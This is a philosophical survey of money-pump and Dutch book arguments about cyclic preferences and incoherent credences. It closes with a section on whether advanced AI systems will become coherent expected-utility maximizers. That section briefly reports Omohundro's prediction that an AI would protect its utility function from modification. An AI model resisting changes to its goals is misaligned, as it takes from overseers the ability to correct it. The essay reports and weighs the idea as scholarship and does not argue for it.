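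Rabinowicz accepts that the pump works but denies that this alone makes the preferences irrational. Imagine a married couple who share a fruit bowl. The wife prefers quince to apple and apple to pear, while the husband prefers pear to quince. A trader lets her swap their apple for a quince, then lets him swap the quince for a pear, then lets her swap the pear for an apple, charging a cent each time. The couple lose 3 cents, though neither has cyclic preferences and both can see what is happening. Rabinowicz thinks that one person's decisions at different times may be no better coordinated than the couple's, and that good coordination over time is desirable but not rationally required.

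The comparison seems weaker for an agent with cyclic preferences than for one that expects to be brainwashed. Like the wife, the agent that expects brainwashing has another's judgment to distrust, that of its future self. An agent with cyclic preferences agrees with its future self about every pair of fruits, so the problem can't be only a failure to coordinate. Rabinowicz acknowledges this difference.

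### The resolute chooser

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen proposed a way to keep cyclic preferences without losing money. A resolute agent considers every outcome it could reach, picks an acceptable one, makes a plan that leads to it, and follows the plan. In the pump where the agent is asked for a cent at the start, it can plan to refuse all three offers and keep its apple.

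When the trader makes offer 3, this agent has an apple and can have a quince, which it prefers. Gustafsson argues that each account of why it refuses runs into trouble:

- If it still prefers the quince, all things considered, it is acting against everything it cares about.
- If adopting the plan changed its preference, the cycle has gone, and an agent that has to drop its cyclic preferences to stay safe is hardly evidence in their favor.
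- If adopting the plan made it unable to accept, it had an extra option at the start, that of tying its own hands, which the original problem did not include. A trader could face it with a version in which tying its hands costs too much.

According to Rabinowicz, McClennen holds that committing to a plan changes a person's later evaluations. Rabinowicz sees nothing incoherent in this, but he treats it as a matter of self-control, which people have to different degrees and can improve with practice.

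Resolute choice weakens the pragmatic reading as much as refusing one of the three election bets does, since it gives the agent another way to keep its money. But resolute choice requires an acceptable outcome to plan for, and it is doubtful whether an agent with cyclic preferences has one.

### The logic of "better than"

Someone who prefers pear to apple and also apple to pear seems to contradict themselves, and the usual definition of preference rules this out. On that definition, an agent prefers one thing to another when they rank the first at least as high as the second and do not rank the second at least as high as the first. The definition does not rule out cycles of three, such as preferring pear to orange, orange to apple, and apple to pear. To derive a contradiction from these preferences, one has to infer from the first two that the agent prefers pear to apple, and that inference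 assumes transitivity.

Transitivity may come from the meaning of comparative words. If one road is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third, and anyone who denies this has misunderstood "longer". Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, calls betterness the comparative of goodness, and in *Weighing Goods* (1991) he treats the transitivity of comparatives as a matter of logic. On this view, an agent that judges quince better than apple, pear better than quince and apple better than pear has three opinions that can't all be true. Howson and Urbach find the same fault in prices that can't all be fair.

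Larry Temkin disagrees. He and Stuart Rachels developed "spectrum arguments", which use a series of painful experiences, each slightly milder than the one before but lasting far longer. Each step seems to make things worse, yet the very long stretch of mild discomfort at the end seems better than the short period of agony at the beginning. Temkin explains this by proposing that the considerations that matter in comparing two options may depend on which two they are. In *Reply to Horta* (2014), he still accepts that if A is better than B, then B isn't better than A. He rejects only the inference that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

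Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, presents spectrum arguments that combine good and bad experiences. An opponent of transitivity must then either give up the notion of a good thing or accept that something good is worse than something that isn't good. Nebel considers this impossible and concludes that the spectrum arguments must fail.

Temkin's opponents usually hold that each option has its own value, whatever one compares it with. Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, shows that this is not enough to exclude cycles. Suppose three philosophers get fixed marks for their work:

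| | Dina | Ellie | Fumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Elegance | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Funniness | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the better philosopher is the one who does better in most respects, Dina is better than Ellie, Ellie is better than Fumi, and Fumi is better than Dina. Their marks don't change between comparisons, and the cycle comes from the rule for combining the marks. Adding them up instead puts Dina first with 11, Ellie second with 7, and Fumi third with 3.

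Mr. S. fits this pattern. Each post has a fixed rank and a fixed salary, and he lets rank decide unless the salaries differ by 1,000 dollars or more. A defender of transitivity can answer that such a rule determines only which post wins, not which is better. Rock, paper and scissors also beat one another in a cycle, and nobody concludes that any of them is better than itself. Muñoz doesn't defend majority rule as an account of value, since it ignores Dina's enormous lead in depth. Temkin (2014) also complains in *Reply to Persson* that views that give options fixed values but still allow cycles lose much of what made fixed values attractive.

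Less suspicious rules can also produce cycles. Rabinowicz borrows an example from George Schumm in which each of three boxes holds a red, a blue and a green Christmas ball. Someone likes the red ball in box 1 better than the one in box 3, the blue ball in box 2 better than the one in box 1, and the green ball in box 3 better than the one in box 2. They can't see any other difference between balls of the same color. If they prefer a box that is better in one color and looks the same in the other two, they prefer box 2 to box 1, box 3 to box 2 and box 1 to box 3.

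But this person has overlooked some evidence. Gustafsson uses the example of lumps of sugar in coffee to point out that people can detect small differences indirectly. The red ball in box 1 looks different from the one in box 3, but the red ball in box 2 looks the same as the one in box 3, so the reds in boxes 1 and 2 must differ. Box 2 is then better than box 1 on blue but not equal to it in everything else, which weakens the case for the cycle.

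By the logic of comparatives, a cyclic ranking is therefore inconsistent if it ranks things by how much they have of a single quality, such as goodness. Mr. S.'s preferences are harder to call inconsistent, because he can say that he prefers one post to another without meaning that it has more of anything. To show that he contradicts himself, one has to show that preferring is, or ought to be, a comparison of amounts.

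### Davidson on what preferences are

Davidson later held that transitivity is part of what it is to have preferences, so one needn't show separately that cyclic preferences are inconsistent. In "Mental Events" (1970), he compared attributing beliefs and desires to measuring length. A report that three rods were each longer than the next, in a circle, would discredit the measurements. Likewise, if someone's choices were constantly cyclic, we would have no good grounds for saying that he preferred one thing to another.

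This view is the operationalist reading applied to preferences, and it has a similar difficulty. If cyclic preferences are impossible, nobody can be at fault for having them. Davidson avoided this result by requiring only that preferences be coherent on the whole. An agent whose preferences are mostly transitive can then have an occasional cycle, which counts as a failure by a standard that applies to anyone who has preferences at all.

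Mr. S. is a hard case even for this milder claim, because we know the reason behind each of his comparisons and the cycle doesn't tempt us to think that we have misread him. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky found that some real people also choose in predictable circles among gambles, going by the prize when the odds are close and by the odds when they are far apart. Davidson and colleagues, writing in 1955, treated preferences as lasting dispositions and choices as evidence for them, so they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if he had changed his mind between choices. But a change of mind is a poor explanation of a pattern that one can predict in advance.

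Davidson's view explains why transitivity is a standard for preferences and not just a convenient habit, but it doesn't show that a particular cycle is a contradiction. The agent's other preferences may be orderly enough for us to know exactly which option it prefers in each pair.

### Choosing from all three

Suppose the agent prefers a quince to an apple, a pear to a quince, and an apple to a pear, and someone offers it all three at once and lets it take one for free. Whichever it takes, it passes up a fruit it prefers. This was the first complaint about Mr. S. Voorhoeve, reviewing Temkin's book on transitivity, makes the same point about betterness. He argues that if every option is worse than some other, judgments about what is better can't guide a choice.

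The argument needs no trader, money or sequence of offers, but it does assume that a rational choice is one to which the agent prefers no other available option. This assumption is open to question. Rabinowicz suggests that a preference for quince over apple is a judgment about which to choose when those are the only two options. On this view, cyclic preferences over three options are three judgments about three different pairs, and none of them is about what to choose when all three are available. He calls a cycle "benign" if the agent can still make a rational choice from the full set, and "vicious" if not.

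*Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a rule that would make the fruit cycle benign. The rule forbids an option only if the agent prefers another available option that also beats everything the first one beats. It allows the apple, the quince and the pear. It forbids the apple less 1 cent when the free apple is on offer, because the agent prefers the free apple, which beats the same rivals. A resolute agent could use this rule to decide what to aim for.

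The rule permits the agent to choose, but the agent's preferences among the three fruits no longer influence which one it takes. Rabinowicz has a version of the voting paradox that makes this look worse, with 100 options that the agent judges in 100 respects. Each option is better than the one before in 99 respects, and the first is better than the last in 99. Whatever the agent picks, another option is better in all respects but one. Rabinowicz notes that people have often called all the options in such a cycle equally worthy of choice, but this is odd advice for an agent who can see that a better option is available.

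Of the depragmatized arguments against cyclic preferences, this one is closest to the case against incoherent prices. It resembles Vineberg's version, in which the agent's valuations fail by the agent's own standard. Someone could avoid the charge by denying that preferences between two things bear on choices among three. They would then have to explain why their preference for quince over apple stops counting against the apple when a pear is also available, even though the pear changes nothing about either fruit.

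### Outcomes that include their history

All these arguments assume that the agent ends up with the apple it started with. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) questions this with a traveler who pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another 50 to go to Berkeley, and another 50 to return to San Francisco. If an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, the traveler seems to have paid 150 dollars to end up where they started. But if an outcome is a whole course of events, the traveler may simply like going in a circle. No set of choices can then be incoherent, because some assignment of values always ranks the history in which the agent made exactly those choices above every other.

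The reply is more than a trick, since people often care about histories. The same essay mentions someone who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years. No state of the world at a single moment determines whether the writer succeeded. Davidson and colleagues similarly treated an option today and the same option tomorrow as different options, so that changes in taste would not count as violations of transitivity.

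Redescribing the options can also remove an apparent cycle that was never a fault. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Staying at home feels cowardly to this person when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. If we treat staying at home in these two cases as different options, the preferences no longer form a cycle.

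If we could separate outcomes wherever we liked, however, no preferences would ever be cyclic, and transitivity would forbid nothing. One way to test such a distinction is to ask what else the agent would do. A traveler who enjoys the circuit should be willing to buy it as a single 150-dollar tour. The fruit trader's customer presumably won't pay 3 cents just to keep an apple, and in that case the customer doesn't value the round of swaps. But an agent could get around this test by saying that it values the swaps only when they come one at a time.

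Gustafsson therefore limits redescription by treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Rationality permits caring about cowardice, so the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes. But it doesn't permit caring, for its own sake, about whether one is the victim of a money pump. Once the agent knows that it won't end up with the free apple, the free apple is a sunk cost, and "an apple less 1 cent that I could have had for nothing" is no worse than any other apple less 1 cent. Gustafsson applies the same reasoning to agents that want to stick to a plan just because they made it.

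This verdict is open to dispute, since plenty of people would rather lose 10 dollars in the street than hand it to a swindler, and they aren't obviously irrational. As Gustafsson acknowledges, the principle also substantially restricts what an agent may care about, which purely formal theories of decision avoid doing. Anyone who thinks rationality lets people care about whatever they like can't use the principle, and so has no general way to show that the traveler with cyclic preferences is irrational.

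## Cases where exploitability and inconsistency come apart

An agent with prices of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70 in the election example is exploitable and also seems to contradict itself, so the example doesn't show which of the two is the fault. In harder cases, a bookie can take money from people whose opinions seem perfectly reasonable, or people have inconsistent opinions that no bookie can profit from.

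### A plan to respond badly to evidence

Under conditionalization, the usual Bayesian rule for changing credences, an agent that learns E and nothing else should adopt its old conditional credence in H given E as its new credence in H. That conditional credence is the agent's old credence that H and E are both true, divided by its old credence in E.

Suppose E is the proposition that Friday's poll will put the first candidate ahead, and H is the proposition that this candidate will win. On Monday an agent has credence 0.50 in E and 0.40 in "H and E", so its conditional credence in H given E is 0.80. But it plans to adopt a credence of only 0.60 in H if the poll puts the candidate ahead. A bookie who knows this can use three bets, following a method that David Lewis devised and Paul Teller first reported in 1973:

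1. On Monday the agent pays 0.80 for a ticket on H, with a refund if E is false.
2. On Monday it also pays 0.10 for a ticket that pays 0.20 if E is true.
3. If E turns out true, the bookie buys a ticket on H from the agent on Friday for 0.60.

| What happens | Ticket on H, bought at 0.80 | Ticket on E | Ticket on H, sold at 0.60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and H | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
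| E but not H | −0.80 | +0.10 | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| Not E | 0 | −0.10 | No sale | −0.10 |

The agent considers each bet fair when making it. Without the second bet, the agent would lose 0.20 if the poll favored the candidate and nothing otherwise. The second bet spreads that loss over both cases. Philosophers call this a Dutch strategy because the bookie waits to see what happens before making the last bet.

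Bas van Fraassen pointed out that a bookie has no sure way to exploit an agent that hasn't decided how to respond to the poll. The agent might move to 0.60 or to 0.90, and the bookie has to know which to decide whether to buy or sell on Monday. So the argument counts against planning to break the rule, but not against breaking it without a plan.

Conditionalizing does not always prevent a loss either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Dimitri Gallow (2019) that agents who conditionalize are exploitable if the possible pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose three candidates are equally likely to win, and a friend will tell the agent either that the first has lost or that the third has lost. Conditionalizing on either fact raises the agent's credence in the second candidate from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookie can buy a ticket on the second candidate from the agent for 1/3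 before the friend's report and sell it back for 1/2 afterwards. The agent would avoid this loss by also considering how the friend chose what to report.

In the poll example, the agent's fault does seem to be present on Monday. Christensen argues in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* that the bookie needn't wait. If the agent thinks 0.60 would be the reasonable credence in H after learning E, that justifies selling a ticket on H on Monday for 0.60, with a refund if E is false. But the agent's conditional credence justifies buying the same ticket that day for 0.80. Together with the side bet, these trades make an ordinary Dutch book.

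The argument works only if the agent considers the planned credence reasonable. Christensen imagines that if he heard a friend was trying to quit smoking, he would come to believe strongly that the friend would succeed. Knowing this about himself gives him no reason to bet on the friend's success now. In Patrick Maher's example, a superior being offers someone eternal bliss for coming to believe that pigs can fly. This person might plan to take a drug that produces the belief, yet not think the belief would be reasonable.

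### Distrusting one's future self

In 1984 van Fraassen constructed a Dutch strategy against anyone who, like the agent that expected to be brainwashed, violates Reflection by not deferring to their future credences. Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, whose only effect is to make people believe they can fly. Suppose a man who has just taken it has credence 0.01 that he can fly, and knows that in an hour his credence will be 0.99. A bookie buys a ticket from him now for 0.01 that pays 1 if he can fly, and sells it back in an hour for 0.99, so the man loses 0.98 for certain. To satisfy Reflection, he would have to be confident now that he can fly.

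Nothing seems wrong with the man's present credences. He expects his future credence to be unreasonable, so that credence doesn't justify any bets now. So Christensen's single-time version of the argument doesn't apply to him.

The difference might instead lie in what the bookie knows. A bookie who could foresee every change of mind could exploit anyone. In Mahtani's example, someone's credence that a cricket match will be cancelled rises from 0.50 to 0.75, perhaps because storm clouds have gathered. A bookie who knew this in advance could buy a ticket for 0.50 and sell it back for 0.75. Christopher Hitchcock therefore emphasized in 2004 that a bookie may be using information the agent lacks.

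This may explain an example from William Talbott. A woman is nearly certain that she ate spaghetti last night, but she expects that in a year she will have forgotten and give it a credence of only 0.10. She is right not to defer to that future credence, and a bookie might have to remember what she had forgotten in order to exploit her. But the man who took LSQ is exploitable even though he knows everything the bookie knows.

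Reflection can even conflict with the probability axioms. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, describes another case from Christensen, in which a woman thinks there is a small chance that she will soon be 0.95 confident that none of her credences is above 0.90. Having that credence would make the proposition false. Conditional on this happening, the axioms require her present credence in the proposition to be 0, while Reflection requires 0.95. A bookie can exploit her whichever requirement she breaks. She could avoid the conflict by being certain that she will never have that credence, but her evidence may not support such certainty.

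Simon Huttegger defends Reflection as an ideal of consistency that an agent in bad circumstances may do best to depart from. This lets him say that the man who took LSQ is reasonable, but it also means that being open to a Dutch strategy doesn't show that someone ought to change their mind.

### Two people who disagree

Christensen's *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991) questions whether Dutch strategies reveal any irrationality, using the example of a book made against a married couple. Suppose the husband has credence 0.70 that tomorrow will be sunny, and his wife has credence 0.50. A bookie sells him a ticket that pays 1 if it is sunny for 0.70, and buys an identical ticket from her for 0.50. Their joint bank account loses 0.20 whatever the weather.

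A bookie can make a Dutch book against a married couple whose credences conflict, but neither spouse need be irrational, since reasonable people can start from different assumptions. If we replace the wife with the husband's own later self, the book against the couple becomes a Dutch strategy against him. Christensen concluded that Dutch strategies don't show any failure of ideal rationality.

Christensen accepted conditionalization, but this conclusion meant giving up the leading argument for it, which relied on Dutch strategies. His single-time version of the argument restores some of that support, because the agent with the bad plan for Friday's poll has conflicting attitudes all on Monday.

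Miller thinks that either Dutch books, Dutch strategies and disagreements all show a failure of ideal rationality or none of them do. In computer science, a "Byzantine fault" is one in which a component gives arbitrary values that the rest of the system can't detect. Miller argues that such a fault, if uncorrected, can make a mind disagree with itself at a single moment, with its later self, or with another person. If so, there is no principled reason to treat only the first as a failure of ideal rationality.

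Even so, a single agent seems relevantly different from a married couple. An agent's credences at one time have to guide a single choice together, whereas a husband and wife can each act on their own forecast. People can also disagree without either making a mistake.

### Incoherent credences and a safe way of choosing

Other agents are incoherent but safe from bookies, such as some of Hedden's agents, which choose by expected value instead of betting at their credences. For an agent of this kind, a ticket on A at price x is fair when

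(credence in A) × (1 − x) = (credence in not-A) × x.

Suppose an agent's credence in A is x, where x isn't 0. By the agent's own credences, a bet that costs $x and pays $1 if A is true has an expected value of zero only if its credence in not-A is 1 − x. So the usual link between credences and bets, which treats $x as the fair price, already assumes that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. That is a large part of what the Dutch book argument is meant to establish.

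One of Pettigrew's examples favors Hedden's way of choosing, which is by expected value. Someone has credence 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation. By the usual link between credences and prices, they should pay 0.98 for a ticket that pays 1 if the proposition is true, risking 0.98 to gain 0.02 although they are equally confident of winning and losing. By expected value, they should pay at most 0.50 for that ticket and at most 0.50 for one on the negation, and a bookie can't exploit those two prices.

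These credences still seem badly wrong, and the person's valuations can show this without a Dutch book. A voucher that pays 1 if the proposition is true and 1 if it is false is a gift of 1. If the person gives tautologies a credence of 1, they value the gift at 1. But if they weight the voucher's payoffs by their credences and add them, they get 1.98, so they would choose the voucher over a certain 1.50. They have valued one payoff in two ways, the fault Ramsey and Skyrms describe.

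Credences can produce such conflicts even if the credences in each claim and its negation add up to 1. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Cináed has credence 0.60 in rain and 0.40 in no rain, but also 0.20 in rain with wind, 0.20 in rain without wind, and 0.30 in each of the two dry possibilities. He must buy either a ticket on rain or a ticket on no rain, and each costs 0.40. If he distinguishes only rain from no rain, the ticket on rain has an expected gain of 0.20 and the other has none. If he distinguishes all four possibilities, the ticket on no rain has the expected gain of 0.20 and the ticket on rain has none.

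Hedden responds that Cináed's credences are irrational. Pettigrew suggests instead that an incoherent agent may be permitted, but not required, to maximize expected value. In that case, the agent might also be permitted to bet at its credences, as the usual argument assumes. A Dutch book argument could then start from the premise that credences are irrational if they permit a sure loss.

Hedden concludes that the standard argument shows at most that some incoherent credences are irrational. He thinks we must accept some requirements on credences as basic because they are plausible in themselves. Armendt takes the same view of the norm against valuing one thing in two ways.

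### Reasonable doubt about a logical truth

In 1990, a person with credence 0.80 in Fermat's Last Theorem was safe from exploitation because nobody knew which way to bet. Doubt about a necessary truth can be reasonable even when someone else knows the answer. About one in fifteen seven-digit numbers is prime, so if someone picks one at random and you have no time to look for factors, 1/15 is a sensible credence that it is prime. But the right answer is a necessary truth, so if the axioms require credence 1 in all necessary truths, your credence should be either 0 or 1. Someone with a computer could find the answer and exploit your credence.

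Guessing that the number is not prime would make you coherent, but it could also make you worse off. With credence 0 that it is prime, you would be willing to take 1 cent for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it is. If you sold such tickets on many similar numbers, you would lose nearly 6 cents a ticket on average, even to customers who know no more arithmetic than you. With credence 1/15, you would refuse to sell at that price.

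One response is to define sure loss more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew suggested in 2020 that a loss is sure only if it happens in every world that is possible as far as the agent can tell. Since you can't tell whether the number is prime, your credence of 1/15 does not expose you to a sure loss under this definition. But it is hard to decide what an agent may fail to rule out. If an agent may leave open that A is true and "A or B" is false, then the election prices might not expose it to a sure loss either.

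The inconsistency readings allow a different answer. Whether someone's beliefs are inconsistent doesn't depend on what anyone knows, as the encyclopedia points out, but whether the person is reasonable may. Someone who doubts an unproved theorem can therefore have inconsistent credences and be entirely reasonable. The pragmatic reading lacks this distinction, and its answer changes when someone can use a computer to settle whether the theorem is true.

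### Loss under every interpretation

Mahtani proposes a criterion that would separate some of these cases, based on a standard definition of logical inconsistency. The sentences "all pencils are fish" and "there is a pencil that is not a fish" are inconsistent because they can't both be true, whatever "pencil" and "fish" mean. Someone who believes only the first is badly mistaken but not inconsistent, since the sentence could be true if its words meant something else. Similarly, an agent is incoherent on Mahtani's criterion if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the sentences involved. She imagines a bookie who can see the agent's credences and understands words such as "all" and "not", but doesn't know what the other words mean.

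In Mahtani's main example, Alan has credence 0.60 in "all whales are mammals" and 0.50 in its negation. He pays 1.10 for tickets on both and gets back exactly 1, whatever "whale" means. She reports that every violation of the probability axioms is incoherent by this criterion.

The election shows how she must understand the axioms. Nothing in the form of the sentences prevents two candidates from both winning. The agent who prices A at 0.30, B at 0.30 and "A or B" at 0.70 loses anyway, by 1.10 if both win and by 0.10 otherwise. If it instead prices "A or B" at 0.50, sells that ticket, and buys tickets on A and B for 0.30 each, it loses 0.10 if at most one of them wins but gains 0.90 if both do. These three credences alone are therefore not incoherent. If the agent is also certain that A and B won't both win, it will pay 1 for a ticket on "A and B won't both win", and then it loses 0.10 under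 every interpretation.

Reflection fails the test. In Mahtani's example, Delia has credence 0.70 that kebabs are healthy, and thinks there is a 0.20 chance that by ten o'clock she will be drunk and irrationally give it 0.90. A bookie can use three bets to make her lose 0.04 either way:

1. She pays 0.04 for a ticket that pays 0.20 if her credence at ten is 0.90.
2. She sells a ticket on "kebabs are healthy" for 0.70, which the bookie returns for a refund if her credence at ten is not 0.90.
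3. If he sees at ten that her credence is 0.90, he sells her a ticket on the same sentence for 0.90.

The first two bets contain the word "credence", which the bookie can't interpret. Suppose he sees that her credence has reached 0.90 and makes the third bet. On an interpretation that makes "her credence at ten is 0.90" false and "kebabs are healthy" true, she loses 0.04 on the first bet, breaks even on the second by refunding the bookie's 0.70, and gains 0.10 on the third, for a profit of 0.06. She is not incoherent, because she avoids a loss on some interpretations.

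For the same reason, an agent needn't be certain what its own credences are. On the older understanding of a Dutch book, a bookie who can see the agent's credences can exploit any uncertainty the agent has about them.

Mahtani leaves open whether coherence requires conditionalization. The strategy against the agent with the poll works under every interpretation of H and E, provided that the bookie knows in advance how the agent would respond to E. Whether the bookie should know this depends on whether such responses are relevant to coherence. Mahtani notes that conditionalization also seems to forbid forgetting, since it requires someone who is certain today that they are eating meatballs to still be certain of this in a year. One could amend the rule to cover only agents that haven't lost any evidence.

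Her criterion counts only some doubts about necessary truths as incoherent. A credence below 1 in a truth of logic is incoherent, however complicated the sentence is. But a credence of 1/15 that a certain number is prime is not, because "prime" is not a logical word and bets based on that credence lose money only under some interpretations.

The table compares the criterion with the other readings. The "conflicting valuations" column gives the view of Ramsey, Skyrms and Armendt, and the "defective beliefs" column gives Christensen's.

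| Case | Pragmatic | Conflicting valuations | Defective beliefs | Operationalist | Mahtani's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to adopt 0.60 in H on learning E | At fault if a bookie knows the plan | At fault if the plan includes a valuation | At fault if the agent endorses the plan | Not at fault | Open |
| Expects a drug to distort future credences | Open to loss, so at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault |
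| Two people disagree | The couple loses, but neither is at fault alone | Not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| Has 0.99 in a claim and in its negation, and bets by expected value | No Dutch book, but makes worse choices | At fault | At fault | Not at fault | At fault only if prices match credences |
| Has 1/15 that a seven-digit number is prime | At fault if an opponent can check | At fault, but perhaps blameless | At fault by an ideal standard | Depends on what counts as a sure loss | Not at fault |

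The pragmatic reading does worst on the drug case, where being exposed to loss doesn't indicate bad thinking. The operationalist reading misses the inconsistency in the fourth case, because prices of 0.50 and 0.50 don't show that the person is nearly certain of both a claim and its negation. The two inconsistency readings give the most plausible verdicts overall, though their verdict on the plan depends on what counts as endorsing it.

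Mahtani's criterion counts a deluded person with credence 0.60 in "there are at least two things" as incoherent, because the sentence contains only logical words, although the person's fault seems to be delusion. She considers responding by limiting what the bookie knows about the world. Joel Pust objected in 2021 that her account of logical form is too narrow. On an account he finds more plausible, uncertainty about one's own credences and violations of Reflection are both incoherent after all.

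Mahtani's later paper *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* is more pessimistic. It notes that a "guaranteed" loss could mean a loss in every possible world, in every world where the agent has its actual credences, or under every interpretation of the sentences. Each reading supports different requirements. For example, if the loss must occur in every metaphysically possible world, anyone less than certain that George Orwell is Eric Blair is open to a guaranteed loss, since the two names refer to one man. The paper finds problems with combining the readings, accepting all of them or choosing one, and concludes that the theorems can't justify any principle of rationality. This conclusion seems too strong for the prices of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70, which lose money on all three readings. It is more convincing for Reflection and for doubts about necessary truths, where whether the loss is guaranteed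 depends on the reading.

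## Which reading predicts that capable AI systems will be coherent

Some writers on AI safety have used Dutch book and money-pump arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Whether incoherence is irrational is a different question. Capable systems might become coherent because incoherence led to losses, even if it was not irrational, or they might remain irrationally incoherent because nobody found the problem worth fixing.

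The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the prediction in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He assumed that an AI has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. He argued that it would turn its goals into a utility function, which scores outcomes numerically, then maximize the function's expected value and protect it from modification. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discusses the paper in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

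Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) with an example that involves no trader. A hospital administrator has a fixed budget and cares only about how many lives it saves. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one child, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more lives for less money. Yudkowsky argues that unless the administrator spends as if every life had the same price, he could save more people by moving money around. Yudkowsky assumes that the administrator wants to save as many lives as possible and doesn't try to prove that he should.

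In a summary that Richard Ngo quotes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Yudkowsky predicts that strong optimization will remove violations of coherence "so easily computed as to be humanly predictable". A powerful AI would then look coherent to people, even if a better reasoner could find violations. He doesn't expect perfect coherence, because it would usually take too much computation. More recently, *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives "selection against exploitable inconsistencies" as one reason to expect agents to behave like expected utility maximizers.

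### The argument in three premises

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the argument for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people at tasks such as science, business and politics. His version has three premises:

1. For each axiom of expected utility theory, someone can offer an agent that violates it a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss.
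2. Artificial general intelligence will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Knowing that a system behaves as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

If no such system is exploitable, and violating any axiom makes a system exploitable, then these systems obey all the axioms and behave as if they maximize expected utility. The last premise makes this conclusion useful. Bales rejects all three premises but thinks weaker versions may be defensible.

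### An axiom without a money pump

The first premise fails for continuity, because Gustafsson's argument for continuity is only close to a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a pear to an apple and an apple to a poisoned apple, but would never give up the apple for a gamble between the pear and the poisoned apple, however small the chance of poison. If it would also rather have a pear and be 1 cent poorer than have the apple, it will pay 1 cent to swap a gamble with a 10 percent chance of poison for a certain pear. It will pay the same amount to remove a 1 percent chance, a 0.1 percent chance, and so on.

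This may look foolish, but the agent isn't certain to lose, since the gamble might have given it the poisoned apple. Bales also doubts that an AI system would have to avoid such behavior. A system designed to promote well-being might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. He suggests either dropping continuity from the argument, though it might then predict very little, or keeping it as a simplifying assumption.

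The converse claim, that agents with coherent preferences never choose a dominated option, has exceptions too. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* reports that an option can have the same expected utility as another that is better in every case, because Savage's theory requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many propositions. Suppose a lottery picks a whole number, and each number has probability 0. One ticket pays nothing. Another pays 1 if the number is 1, 1/2 if it is 2, 1/3 if it is 3, and so on. The second ticket always pays more, but the chance that it pays more than 0.01 is the chance of a number below 100, which is 0. The same holds for any other positive amount, so its expected payoff is 0 and a coherent agent may choose either ticket. *Savage Without Monotonicity* gives a more general account of how such ties arise. They require infinitely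 many possibilities, so they matter less for predicting the behavior of finite machines than for the claim that satisfying the axioms is equivalent to avoiding loss.

### When losses would change a system

The pragmatic reading seems best suited to predicting that capable AI systems will be coherent, because a loss can cause a system to change. Katja Grace (2021) describes three ways this could happen. A system could reform itself, its makers could design it to avoid losses, or the world could favor systems that lose less.

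The AI Impacts page with the fruit example, also by Grace, lists conditions for a system to reform itself. The system must be able to detect its incoherence and change its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority, and the system must take the loss as a reason to change. This last condition may fail, because an agent that loses 3 cents through three swaps it considered improvements could conclude that losing 3 cents is fine.

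Whether a repair is worthwhile also depends on the size of the loss. Suppose an AI purchasing agent makes a million trades a day, and one in 10,000 of them starts a cycle that costs 3 cents. The agent loses 3 dollars a day. If finding and removing the cycle takes 10,000 dollars of computing, the repair takes about nine years to pay for itself. If each cycle costs 30 dollars, the repair pays for itself in under four days. Competition between exploiters could also reduce the losses.

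Bales accepts that developers, market selection and AI systems that help improve other AI systems will all push toward competence. He expects this to make systems less exploitable but doubts it will make them fully immune, because full immunity has limited benefits. An exploiter needs to know the system's preferences and have the means to use them, so a system with cyclic preferences about a rare mineral is safe from anyone who has none of it. Coherent preferences also don't protect a system from fraud, threats or traders who understand the stock market better. Some losses happen without an exploiter, as in the hospital example, but Bales thinks they justify immunity only to the kinds of loss likely to arise naturally.

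Making a system immune to Dutch books and money pumps also takes effort that developers could put into teaching it about financial markets instead. Exact expected utility maximization is computationally intractable for an agent that distinguishes possibilities finely enough, though the agent could approximate the calculation or describe the world more coarsely.

An AI with cyclic preferences also faces a less obvious problem if it trains its own successor. Suppose it prefers quince to apple, pear to quince and apple to pear, and makes the successor coherent by having it prefer pear to apple. The successor will then pay to swap an apple for a pear, even though the original AI prefers the apple.

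Bales takes institutions as some evidence that successful agents can stay exploitable. Company boards face strong commercial pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even if every director's preferences are transitive. He also cites research suggesting that many animals come closer than people to obeying the axioms. More intelligent agents may have subtler preferences, which can conflict in more ways. He considers this evidence suggestive, not decisive.

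He therefore makes only the weaker claim that development will push AI systems toward approximate immunity, mostly in situations they are likely to meet and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. This claim fits the pragmatic reading well because it ties coherence to the losses a system actually faces. AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion about a "coherence force", which it says may be too weak to matter in many cases.

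### Agents that decline to compare

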